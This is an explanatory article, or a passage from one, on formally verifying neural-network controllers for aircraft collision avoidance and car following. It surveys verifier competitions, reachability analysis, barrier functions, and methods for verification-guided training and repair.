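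Each network receives the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height has its own network. A network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system follows the advisory with the lowest score.

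Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks with continuous inputs. They checked ten properties with Reluplex:

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours (the 41 proofs) |
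| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
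| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | No answer | Time ran out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

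In total, there were 130 proofs, 36 violations and five unanswered questions, in about ten days of computing time. The 41 proofs of the first property took 1.5 million splits altogether, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations in a single network.

The two violated properties were the second and the eighth. The developers accepted the 35 violations of the second because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, so the property had been too strict. The violation of the eighth was a real fault, an input for which the network disagreed with the table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

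Verification time also depended heavily on the size of the input set X. Katz and colleagues picked one input and proved that small changes to it could not alter the advisory. The proof took six seconds when each value in the input could shift by up to 0.01, and four hours when each could shift by up to 0.1.

Marzari and colleagues include ACAS among their RL policies, but deep RL did not produce these networks. Engineers calculated the table by dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes to the best action in each state, and then trained the networks to imitate it. Verification is the same either way, since the verifier receives only the weights, but the engineers could compare the violation of the eighth property with the table and see that the network was wrong. A car-following policy trained by deep RL has no such table, so when it violates a property, somebody has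 to judge whether the policy or the property is at fault.

All ten properties concern single advisories. None of the proofs shows that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, because that depends on how both aircraft move afterwards.

### The 2026 verification competition

Verifiers compete every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, whose organisers run all tools on cloud computers of equal cost. In 2026, each of the 186 ACAS Xu tasks had a time limit of 116 seconds. Reluplex had taken 2.7 hours on average for each proof of the first property.

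*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,618 tasks. A correct answer earned ten points, a wrong one lost 150, and running out of time carried no penalty. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The newcomer vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second, ahead of PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Marabou does not appear in either year's ranking.

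The ranking is only a rough guide for choosing a tool, because every benchmark counts equally and most of them involve images, power grids or databases. A developer with a small policy needs only a tool that is good at small networks. Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on small RL policies for games and aircraft. On ACAS Xu, many performed about equally well. On the RL tasks, tools based on bounds outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew, and α,β-CROWN was among the tools that scaled best.

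A new 2026 benchmark for adaptive cruise control has one network and 50 tasks. It exists only in the new version of the competition's specification language, which allows non-linear conditions. These are needed because the safe distance between two cars depends on the squares of their speeds. An engineer with an older tool that accepts only linear conditions can instead cover the curved region of unsafe gaps with many small boxes and prove the property for each.

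Verifiers can have bugs, which matters if a manufacturer wants to use their results in a safety case. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the input said to cause it, but a claim that no violation exists is much harder to check. The competition therefore includes tasks with known answers and others in which the designers have hidden hard-to-find violations.

Rounding is also a source of error because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated rounding error in Reluplex but admitted that they could not guarantee its soundness. In 2026, the competition organisers still needed a special rule for violations that appear or disappear depending on rounding. A manufacturer could reduce these risks by requiring a small safety margin in every property and confirming each proof with a second, independently written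 tool.

### From benchmark networks to driving models

The networks in the competition vary enormously in size, and so do the properties:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier should prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Correct advice over wide ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if every pixel value shifts by up to 1/255 |
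| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | The label stays the same under small pixel changes |
| VGGNet16 classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | The label stays the same if between one and all pixels change slightly |

The car-following policy, with about 150 weights, is far smaller than any of these networks. Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super has 32 billion parameters, about 230 times as many as VGGNet16, and even this ratio understates the gap between the model and what current tools can verify. Some of the VGGNet16 tasks change only one pixel, so X is tiny, and a task's inclusion in the benchmark does not mean that any tool solved it. Large driving models also build on transformers, whose internal operations are harder to bound than ReLU units. Alpamayo 2 Super is more than 400,000 times the size of the largest vision transformer in the table, which its designers deliberately kept shallow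 and narrow.

Training can make a network easier to verify, but with a trade-off. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained for this purpose on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. One of them labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of the test images that the label stays correct when each pixel value shifts by up to 2/255, and it reached no result within 1,000 seconds for 6.6%. A wider version of the network was slightly more accurate, but α,β-CROWN reached no result for 14.3% of the images.

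These image properties are also much weaker than the rules for the car-following policy, because each covers only images close to one photograph, while an authority would want to know about every photograph that contains a car ahead. Some researchers address this with a second network that generates images. In one benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a camera image with a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the true distance. The property can then be stated in metres rather than pixels, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which are at most 64 by 64 pixels. For example, the proof does not cover fog if the generator never produces foggy images.

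### Finding every unsafe input

Enumeration methods calculate the complete set of inputs in X that lead to an unsafe output, which is more useful to an engineer than a single violation. For the car-following policy, this set might be a thin region of short gaps and moderate closing speeds where the policy brakes too gently. The engineer could then add such situations to the training or assess how often they occur on real roads.

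This is harder than deciding whether a violation exists. Marzari and colleagues classify it as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the assignments that make a Boolean formula true. The exact method keeps splitting X until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It took 6,352 seconds on VCAS, a network that gives aircraft vertical collision-avoidance advice.

Approximate methods are far faster. PREMAP encloses parts of the unsafe region with bounds, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe also rely on random samples. The table lists the share of the unsafe region each method found, its error and running time.

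| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8%, error 0%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, error 0.02%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, error 0.06%, 0.3 s |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 75.5%, error 0%, 32 s | 76.5%, error 0.27%, 2 s | 76.8%, error 0.3%, 4.5 s |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 75.1%, error 0%, 85 s | 76.5%, error 0.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, error 0.3%, 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin (aircraft formation) | 78.7%, error 0%, 656 s | 85.0%, error 0.3%, 260 s | 90.1%, error 0.3%, 66 s |

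RF-ProVe was about 20,000 times faster than the exact method on VCAS, but it missed nearly a tenth of the unsafe region there and almost a quarter on two of the other tasks. These omissions hardly matter for choosing new training situations, but they would be a serious problem if the developer treated everything outside the reported region as safe. The error figures are reassuring only about false alarms, since they seem to measure how much of the reported region is actually safe.

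All the policies in this comparison choose from a short list of actions rather than outputting a continuous acceleration, and none of them drives a car.

### What probabilistic guarantees give up

Probabilistic verification limits the share of inputs in X that can be unsafe, rather than proving that none are. In the simplest version, a tester draws a million random inputs from X and finds that the policy acts safely on all of them. If more than three in a million inputs in X were unsafe, the probability of this result would be below 5%. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the unsafe share is at most three in a million. The method works equally well for a network with 150 weights or 32 billion, because it only requires running the network.

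More refined methods combine sampling with bounds. Marzari and colleagues' PT-LiRPA bounds the probability of an unsafe action and, unlike some older methods, doesn't assume a particular kind of sensor noise. The verifier NNV also has a probabilistic mode for networks too large for its exact analysis.

Unsafe inputs can still exist under such a guarantee, and at 95% confidence about one in twenty such guarantees may be wrong. Most importantly for driving, the limit applies only to the distribution from which the samples came. A tester who samples gaps and speeds uniformly from X gives every combination the same weight, but in real traffic some combinations occur constantly and others never do. If the unsafe inputs lie at gaps and speeds where drivers often cut in, their share on the road could be much higher than three in a million. A proof for all of X does not depend on how often each input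 occurs.

Even if the distribution were right, three in a million may not be small. The car-following policy makes ten decisions per second, so it would make an unsafe one about once every nine hours of driving within X, on average. Gap and speed barely change within a tenth of a second, so a car that enters an unsafe region probably stays there for several decisions in a row, long enough for small errors to add up.

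## Proving the whole driving loop safe over time

Suppose a verifier has proved that the car-following policy always commands its full braking of 3 m/s² when the gap is below 40 metres and the leader is slower. The car, driving at 30 m/s, comes up behind a truck travelling at a steady 10 m/s. The policy brakes fully at 40 metres, as the verifier proved. But removing a closing speed of 20 m/s at this rate takes 67 metres of gap, so the car hits the truck at a relative speed of 12.6 m/s.

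Once the gap was below 40 metres, no decision could have prevented the crash, so none of the decisions made after that point was wrong. The car should have started braking at 67 metres, where the rule did not require braking. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "losing set" for the states from which an unsafe state is eventually unavoidable. A gap of 40 metres at a closing speed of 20 m/s is in this set, even though the car has not hit anything yet. Checking decisions one at a time cannot reveal this unless somebody has already worked out the losing set and written it into the rule.

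### Following all possible drives at once

Closed-loop reachability analysis adds a model of how the vehicle and its surroundings move. It also needs the policy, a set of starting states, a time horizon and a set of unsafe states. For car following, the starting set could contain all gaps from 60 to 80 metres and all closing speeds from 4 to 6 m/s. The horizon could be ten seconds, and the unsafe states are those with a gap of zero or less.

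The tool then repeats three steps until it reaches the horizon:

1. It passes the current set of states through the network and calculates a set that contains every acceleration the policy could command.
2. It passes the states and accelerations through the vehicle model and calculates a set that contains every state up to the next decision, a tenth of a second later.
3. It checks whether this set overlaps the unsafe states.

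If there is never an overlap and the model is right, no drive from the starting set can crash within ten seconds. An overlap may indicate a real crash or, as in single-decision checks, a false alarm. Better programming cannot remove this uncertainty altogether. Kresse and colleagues note that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, so no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

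### How the over-approximation grows

A false alarm becomes more likely with every step. Suppose the closing speed w is between 4 and 6 m/s and the policy removes half of it each second. (In this simplified model, the speed changes once a second.) The interval calculation ignores how quantities depend on each other, so it gets worse while the real situation improves:

| Time | True closing speed | Width | Interval calculation | Width |
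|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 to 6 m/s | 2 | 4 to 6 m/s | 2 |
| 1 second | 2 to 3 m/s | 1 | 1 to 4 m/s | 3 |
| 2 seconds | 1 to 1.5 m/s | 0.5 | −1 to 3.5 m/s | 4.5 |

In the first second, the policy reduces the closing speed by between 2 and 3 m/s. The interval calculation subtracts the largest reduction from the lowest speed (4 − 3 = 1) and the smallest reduction from the highest speed (6 − 2 = 4). Neither combination can occur, because a car closing at 4 m/s loses 2 m/s and a car closing at 6 m/s loses 3 m/s.

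The interval's width grows by half each second and reaches 115 m/s after ten seconds. The car actually closes in by at most 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 metres, so a starting gap of 20 metres is always safe. But the intervals allow it to close in by 6 + 4 + 3.5 + 4 + 5.4 = 22.9 metres within five seconds, so the tool reports a possible crash.

Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces helps over short periods. To bring the width back down to 2 m/s, the tool needs 58 pieces after ten seconds and more than 3,300 after twenty. If several quantities are uncertain, the number of pieces for each must be multiplied together.

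### Keeping track of the dependence

A better method records where the uncertainty comes from. It writes the closing speed as w = 5 + e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The policy removes 2.5 + 0.5e in the first second, which leaves 2.5 + 0.5e, and this expression has exactly the true range of 2 to 3 m/s. After another second the result is 1.25 + 0.25e, which is also exact.

Star sets apply this idea to several quantities at once. A star set consists of a centre point plus a number of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an unknown, and a list of linear constraints on the unknowns. The constraints let the tool treat an undecided hidden unit as network verifiers do, either by splitting the star into two cases or, faster but less exactly, by enclosing the unit's output between straight lines. (Zonotopes, which several tools use, are similar sets in which each unknown simply ranges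 from −1 to 1.)

Star sets are less suited to curved relationships such as air drag, which grows with the square of the speed. If the speed is 30 + e, its square is 900 + 60e + e². A star set keeps the first two terms but has to replace e² with an interval from 0 to 1. A Taylor model keeps a whole polynomial in the unknowns, up to a chosen degree, and adds an interval that contains everything left over. The number of terms can grow quickly with the number of unknowns. A polynomial of degree five has up to 462 terms with six unknowns and 6,188 with twelve.

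Neither representation stops the growth completely. A policy network is nonlinear, so each step adds a small error interval, which later steps can enlarge. Marzari and colleagues observe the same problem in reachability methods based on linear approximations, which become more conservative as the horizon gets longer.

### What current tools can prove

An annual competition for these tools shows how far they have got. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results of four tools on 12 tasks. CORA uses a curved variant of zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines network bounds from the α,β-CROWN family with Taylor models, JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the motion, and immrax works with intervals and polytopes. The tools ran on the same hardware. These tasks are the most relevant to driving or the most revealing about the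 limits:

| Task | State variables | Decisions within the horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 in 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1–3.2 s |
| Simple car model, steering to a target | 4 | 50 in 10 s | Three tools proved it, in 7–11 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary RL | 4 | 30 in 6 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 s, CORA in 412 s |
| Same robot, RL adapted for verification | 4 | 30 in 6 s | All four tools proved it, in 2–33 s |
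| Quadrotor holding its height | 12 | 50 in 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 500 in 10 s | CORA proved it in 227 s, for a much smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking, RL | 4 | 40 in 40 s | No tool proved it for the full starting set |

The cruise-control task resembles the running example. The network has five layers of 20 units and receives the gap, the car's own speed, the relative speed and two settings. The lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead at about 32 m/s and then brakes at roughly 2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the follower, which starts at about 30 m/s, must stay back by at least ten metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds.

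This proof covers a whole drive, and immrax completes it in 0.12 seconds, but the task is easy. A car that held its speed would still be about 67 metres behind its leader after five seconds, when the rule requires about 52 metres. It would break the rule less than two seconds later and, if the leader kept braking, hit the leader after about ten seconds. The proof therefore rules out some serious faults, such as accelerating towards the leader, but it does not show that the network brakes when it has to. Showing that would require a time horizon long enough for the danger to develop.

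In the robot task, the training method affected how hard the controller was to verify. The developers trained an ordinary controller on single states and an adapted one by passing whole sets of states through the network during RL training. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting area into 640 pieces to verify the ordinary controller, but only 25 to verify the adapted one. JuliaReach could verify only the adapted controller.

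The two hardest tasks have just four state variables each, so the number of variables is not the only obstacle. For the pole on a cart, the controller makes 50 decisions a second, and each one adds some over-approximation. CORA completed a proof after each starting range was shrunk to 40%, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. The docking task remains unsolved, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the permitted speed being a nonlinear function of the distance to the target. CORA's simulated runs of the task looked stable, but its calculated set grew out of control. JuliaReach could prove the property when the range of starting velocities was halved.

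The result of verification can also depend on how the controller's timing is modeled. In a pendulum task, three tools proved the property using a model in which the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model the controller as reacting continuously, and in that model the same network violates the property. A model of a car therefore has to include the delay between measurement and braking.

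Progress from year to year is modest. The tools solved essentially the same tasks as in 2025, and the main change was that JuliaReach became faster. No network in the competition has more than a thousand units or five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues name RL as the training method for only two of the 12 tasks, the robot and the spacecraft, so the competition does little to fill the gap that Marzari and colleagues see in standard benchmarks for multi-step RL verification.

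### Proofs without a horizon

A single-decision check would have been enough in the truck example if the rule had taken the braking distance into account. Barrier functions make this idea precise. At 3 m/s², the car needs w²/6 metres to remove a closing speed of w, so the function

h = gap − w²/6

gives the gap that would remain after full braking behind a leader at constant speed. (If the car is not closing in, h is simply the gap.) To serve as a barrier function, h must meet three conditions:

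1. It is zero or more in every starting state.
2. It is negative in every unsafe state.
3. Whenever it is zero or more, the policy's action keeps it there until the next decision.

If all three hold, the car never crashes, however long it drives, because each step begins and ends with h at zero or above. At a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 20 m/s, h is −26.7, which is too low for a starting state.

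The third condition is the only one that involves the network. Under full braking h stays constant, because the gap shrinks exactly as fast as the braking distance, so the policy only has to avoid reacting too late. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² for a tenth of a second while closing at 20 m/s, h falls by just over four metres. At closing speeds up to 20 m/s, it is therefore enough for the policy to brake fully whenever h is below five metres. This requirement applies to single decisions, so a network verifier can check it over all gaps and speeds in this range. If the leader may brake, the proof requires a different function. One candidate is the gap minus the RSS safe distance, and the RSS proof by induction has the same structure.

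A Lyapunov function can prove that a system settles to a desired state. The function is zero at that state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every possible drive. For the policy that halves the closing speed w each second, w² is a Lyapunov function because it falls to a quarter of its value every second. This proves that the closing speed tends to zero, which the interval calculation could not prove over any horizon. It does not prove that the car will avoid hitting its leader, because that also depends on the gap between them.

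For car following, researchers can use the physics to choose a formula for the barrier or Lyapunov function. They may not be able to write one for a car that steers and brakes on a bend among other vehicles. In that case, they train a second network to act as the function, penalising it wherever sampled states violate the conditions. Training on samples doesn't prove that this certificate is valid, just as it doesn't prove that the policy is safe. If the learned h is wrong in even one small region, the car can pass from safe to unsafe states there, and the safety argument fails.

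A verifier therefore has to check the conditions for every state, which means analysing the certificate, the policy and the vehicle model together. Marzari and colleagues conclude that these methods shift the burden of verification without removing it, and that they inherit its problems of scale. The advantage is that the verifier has to consider only one step instead of hundreds. (The same functions can also filter a policy's actions during driving.)

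### Training until the proof succeeds

If the proof fails, a developer can retrain the policy and try again, but ordinary retraining may introduce new faults elsewhere. Jin, Tian and colleagues, in *Trainify*, make verification part of the training. They divide the state space into boxes and give the network the limits of the current box instead of the exact state. The network therefore chooses the same action for every state in a box, and the verifier has to run it only once per box, whatever its size. The method alternates between training and checking:

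1. Train the network on the current boxes.
2. For each box the system can reach, apply the network's action to all its states and draw an arrow to every box that could contain a result.
3. Search this graph for violations of a property in temporal logic.
4. If there is a violation, split the boxes where it occurs and continue training.

In car following, one box could contain gaps of 38 to 40 metres and closing speeds of 2 to 3 m/s. If the policy brakes at 1 m/s² there, the gap after a tenth of a second is between 37.7 and 39.8 metres and the closing speed is between 1.9 and 2.9 m/s. These ranges overlap four boxes, including the original one, so the graph contains paths that no car could follow, such as staying in the same box forever. Some violations are therefore false, but Trainify splits the boxes anyway.

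Jin and colleagues compared Trainify with conventional training on six standard control problems, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole, none of which involves traffic. They tested 16 cases with different networks and properties. All 16 Trainify policies passed verification. They checked the conventional policies with Verisig 2.0, a reachability tool based on Taylor models, which verified eight. The comparison makes conventional training look worse than it is, because six of the other eight cases involved properties that Verisig does not support. In the remaining two, Verisig's results were inconclusive and simulations found real violations.

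On the hill problem, Verisig took 46 seconds to verify a network with two layers of 16 units and about an hour for one with two layers of 200. Trainify's verification took 27 and 29 seconds, because its running time depends on the number of boxes and not on the network. On one of the other problems, however, Verisig took 5 seconds and Trainify 89. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten divisions per input, a policy with three inputs needs a thousand boxes and one with twelve needs a trillion.

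Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, adjust the reward rather than the network. Their method, Reintrainer, measures how far the policy is from satisfying a property. Suppose the car-following policy should brake at 2 m/s² or harder in a certain region. The verifier tries weaker versions of the rule and finds that the current network guarantees braking of only 0.5 m/s². Training then penalizes violations, and the penalty depends on this shortfall and on how far the state lies inside the region. Verification and training repeat until the verifier has proved every property.

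On the same six problems, the final Reintrainer policies satisfied all the properties that Yang and colleagues had chosen. Yang and colleagues also tested Trainify and found violations in four of seven cases, no better than conventional training. Their results differ from those of Jin and colleagues partly because the two groups checked different properties. For example, Yang and colleagues checked a rule about single actions for the hill problem. But when stabilising a cart on a spring, both groups required the system to stay in a safe region, and they reported opposite results for Trainify. Anyone relying on either method should repeat the verification on the finished policy with an independent tool.

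Yang and colleagues also report better rewards than all alternatives, but the difference from conventional training is small. On two problems the scores are identical, and on the pendulum the averages are −133 and −143, each with a standard deviation of about 86. They acknowledge that their tool cannot handle randomness or unknown surroundings in properties that span several steps, and that reward adjustments may not be enough for more complicated properties.

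### Repairing a finished policy

Kresse and colleagues change a trained policy only where the proof fails. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that they train like neural networks and can then convert exactly into a digital circuit of logic tables. The circuit rounds its inputs, so the state space again consists of cells with one action each.

ReachECO calculates the reachable states forward in time until the policy's action would lead to a crash. It then looks for another action in that cell. If every action fails, the mistake happened earlier, so it goes back one step and searches for an action that keeps the car safe for two steps, then three, and so on. In the truck example, it would have to go back from 40 metres to about 67. Repairs for different dangers may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one assignment that satisfies all of them and stays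 close to the original policy. ReachECO then verifies the loop again from the first step the repair could have affected.

In the main experiment, a car follows a leader moving at constant speed, with gaps of up to 100 metres. The starting set covered about 96% of the states from which the car could still avoid a crash. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved that the repaired versions never hit the leader, however long they drive. It needs no barrier formula because the calculated set of reachable states eventually stops growing. Once all the states reachable at the next step lie inside the current step's set, later steps add no new states.

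| Method | Result | Time | Share of the policy changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO, losing set known | Proved safe | 2 s | 8% |
| ReachECO, only collisions known | Proved safe | 19 s | 13% |
| Retraining the same kind of controller on failures, losing set known | Proved safe | 25 s | 97% |
| Retraining ordinary ReLU networks on failures, losing set known | Proved safe | 29 minutes | 48% |
| Further RL with a safety rule in the reward, only collisions known | Not proved | 47 s | 41% |

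The last row shows that none of those controllers was completely safe, even in simulation, after 200,000 more training steps, which is a reason not to rely on better training alone. The ReachECO repairs, by contrast, were concentrated near the boundary of the losing set, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. As with the repaired Pong tree, the developer can also list exactly what changed.

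Kresse and colleagues also repaired three controllers for the competition's docking problem and proved them safe until docking. In one case they changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. These proofs do not solve the competition task, because the controllers are circuits and not the original network.

In a third experiment, a simulated vehicle made no unsafe move in 1,000 test drives, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells was enough for a safety proof. Some of those cells hardly ever occurred in the test drives, so Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the repair removed a rare real fault or only a false alarm.

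The method does not yet apply to a conventional network such as Zhu and colleagues', and it has handled only a few state variables. It also becomes slow when the mistake lies many steps before the crash. With gaps of up to 30 metres, repair took 163 seconds on average when the method did not record losing states along the way, and 3 seconds when it had the losing set from the start.

### Other road users

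Real leaders brake, which a constant-speed assumption leaves out. The verifier can account for braking by allowing the leader any acceleration within a range at each step. If that range is −8 to 2 m/s² and the leader starts at 30 m/s, its possible positions after three seconds span 45 metres. Star sets and Taylor models cannot reduce this spread, because it comes from the leader's possible behaviour rather than from approximation error. The proof can succeed only if the policy reacts to what the leader does and keeps a large enough gap for the worst case.

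An aircraft task from the competition shows how much such assumptions matter. Networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can follow the advice more or less strongly. Some tools could not handle all possible responses, so they fixed one. With a medium response, the networks avoided a near-collision for two of four starting climb rates. When the pilot always chose the response that brought the aircraft closer together, the same networks did so for only one.

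Traffic with several learned controllers is even harder to verify, because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Marzari and colleagues discuss checking each controller in a cooperative team separately to keep the effort manageable, but they leave open when this is enough to guarantee the whole team's safety. For instance, two cars approaching a merge could each slow down slightly to let the other in and still arrive at the same point together, although neither move looked unsafe on its own.

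### Cameras and measurement errors

In all these proofs, the policy receives its state directly as numbers. If those numbers come from a sensor with a known maximum error, the engineer can include that error in the loop. Suppose the policy that halves the closing speed uses a measurement that may be up to 0.4 m/s too high or too low. Its braking is then wrong by up to 0.2 m/s each second. The range of possible closing speeds still narrows, from 2 m/s wide to 1.4 m/s, then 1.1 m/s, and approaches 0.8 m/s. A policy that corrects its own errors can therefore tolerate imperfect measurements indefinitely, as long as the limit on the error is right.

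Nobody has a limit on a camera system's measurement error that holds for all weather, light and road users. A closed-loop proof would need a model that produces the camera image for every state of the road. The image-generating networks used in single-decision benchmarks could in principle serve as this model. The verifier would have to pass its sets through the generator, the perception network and the policy at every step, and the over-approximation from each would feed into the next. It is more practical to prove the loop safe for a stated measurement error and to test separately how often the camera system exceeds it.

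### Policies with memory

A policy with memory can brake differently in two situations with identical gaps and speeds. This is useful because a driver who has just seen the brake lights of the car ahead flash should be more careful. A recurrent network stores such information in a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. The verifier must therefore determine which hidden states can occur, as well as which gaps and speeds.

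Most existing methods avoid this by unrolling the network over a fixed number of steps. For the car-following policy, the last ten observations would become 30 inputs to one larger network without memory. According to Marzari and colleagues, unrolling captures the effect of small input disturbances but not the uncertainty about what the policy remembers from before. Other researchers have converted the recurrent network into a finite-state machine, or included the hidden state in a reachability analysis with a known vehicle model. Both can become unmanageable because the number of abstract states grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state or the horizon length.

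Over-approximation is also a particular problem for hidden states, because a set that contains all the possible ones usually contains many that no real drive could produce. An engineer can often see that a reported gap is physically impossible, but cannot judge a hidden state this way because its 64 numbers have no individual meanings. The verifier may therefore report a crash that depends on a hidden state the policy could never reach.

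Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks, and they process a history of varying length instead of updating a hidden state of fixed size. Marzari and colleagues describe verifying transformers over time as an open problem. Every controller in the 2026 competition was a feedforward network without memory.

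## Dividing the driving task so that less has to be proved

Closed-loop proofs soon become impractical as the network, its memory and the surrounding traffic grow. Engineers can reduce the work by using the network for only part of the driving task. The network chooses among options, such as how large a gap to keep or whether to let another car in, and a conventional component carries out the choice within fixed limits.

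For car following, the network could output a desired time gap between 1.5 and 3 seconds instead of an acceleration. A hand-written controller would aim for that gap but brake whenever the actual gap fell below the safe distance. To prove that the car never hits the one ahead, an engineer would assume that the network can request any gap in this range at any moment. A proof under this assumption holds whether the network has 150 weights or 32 billion, and it still holds after retraining.

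### Why a large crash penalty is not enough

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, proposed such a division a year before they published the RSS safe-distance model. Their main reason is that rare accidents may barely affect the average reward. Suppose a drive ends in an accident with probability p, an accident earns −r, and every other drive earns between −1 and 1. Accidents then lower the average reward by pr. If pr is tiny, training may favour a reckless policy that completes more manoeuvres.

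Suppose a completed overtaking manoeuvre earns a reward of 1 and staying behind earns 0. A bold policy completes 90% of its attempts and crashes once in a million attempts, while a cautious one completes 80% and never crashes. With a crash penalty of 1,000, the bold policy averages 0.899 and the cautious one 0.8. The cautious policy scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 100,000. If the bold policy crashed once in a billion attempts, the penalty would have to exceed 100 million.

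Penalties of this size make learning erratic. The variance of the reward, which measures how widely it scatters around its average, is about pr². With one crash in a million drives and a penalty of a million, the variance is about a million, and the developer needs some 100 million drives to estimate the average reward with a standard error of 0.1. If a policy crashes once in a billion drives, it takes a billion simulated drives, on average, to produce a single crash for the algorithm to train on. At about 25 seconds per drive in the paper's merging task, that is nearly 800 years of driving.

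The calculation gives developers a good reason to cap penalties, as Hart and colleagues did. It is less conclusive as an argument that safety cannot be learned, because developers can start simulations in dangerous situations and penalise near misses instead of waiting for crashes to happen by chance. But the average reward then no longer reflects ordinary traffic, so it can't be used to estimate how rare crashes will be on the road.

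Another option is to give safety its own cost and train the policy to keep the average cost below a limit. In Lagrangian methods, the training algorithm raises the weight of this cost while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) points out that neither this approach nor a weighted reward guarantees that the policy obeys a constraint at every moment. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting the average cost still leaves unsafe states too likely for driving.

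Kalweit and colleagues instead remove unsafe actions from the set the network can choose from. The network estimates the future reward of each action, and the training calculation uses only permitted actions. If a fast car is approaching in the left lane, for example, the calculation excludes the reward from moving left at that moment. This works directly for rules about the next action, but the method relies on learned estimates for rules that cover several steps, and those estimates are approximate.

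### Learned desires and a planner with fixed limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the safety limits out of the learning process altogether. Their system arrives at a trajectory in three steps:

1. A learned policy translates the traffic situation into "desires". These are a target speed, one of seven positions across four lanes (the lane centres and the lines between them), and a label for each nearby vehicle: give way, take way or keep a distance.
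2. Fixed formulas assign each possible trajectory a cost that depends on how far it departs from the desires.
3. A planner looks for the cheapest trajectory that also satisfies hard constraints. The car must stay on the roadway and away from the predicted positions of other vehicles.

If the policy labels a merging car "give way", the automated car should reach the point where their paths cross at least half a second after the other car does. If the other car arrives after 0.3 seconds and the automated car after 0.5, the trajectory gets a penalty of 0.3. There is no penalty if the automated car arrives after 0.8 seconds or later. The planner may accept a penalty to better satisfy the other desires, but it must never break a hard constraint.

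With five vehicles nearby, there are 7 × 3⁵ = 1,701 combinations of positions and labels for each target speed. The planner has to keep the car safe for all of them, including absurd ones such as taking way from a truck already in front.

The policy makes a series of small decisions instead of choosing a whole combination at once: whether to change lanes, whether to go ahead, push in or stay, whether to speed up, and how to label each vehicle. Anyone can read this sequence afterwards, but not the reasons for each decision, because a neural network makes the decisions. Smaller decisions also make learning easier. The algorithm can judge some of them by the next two or three seconds instead of the whole 25-second drive, which reduces the variance.

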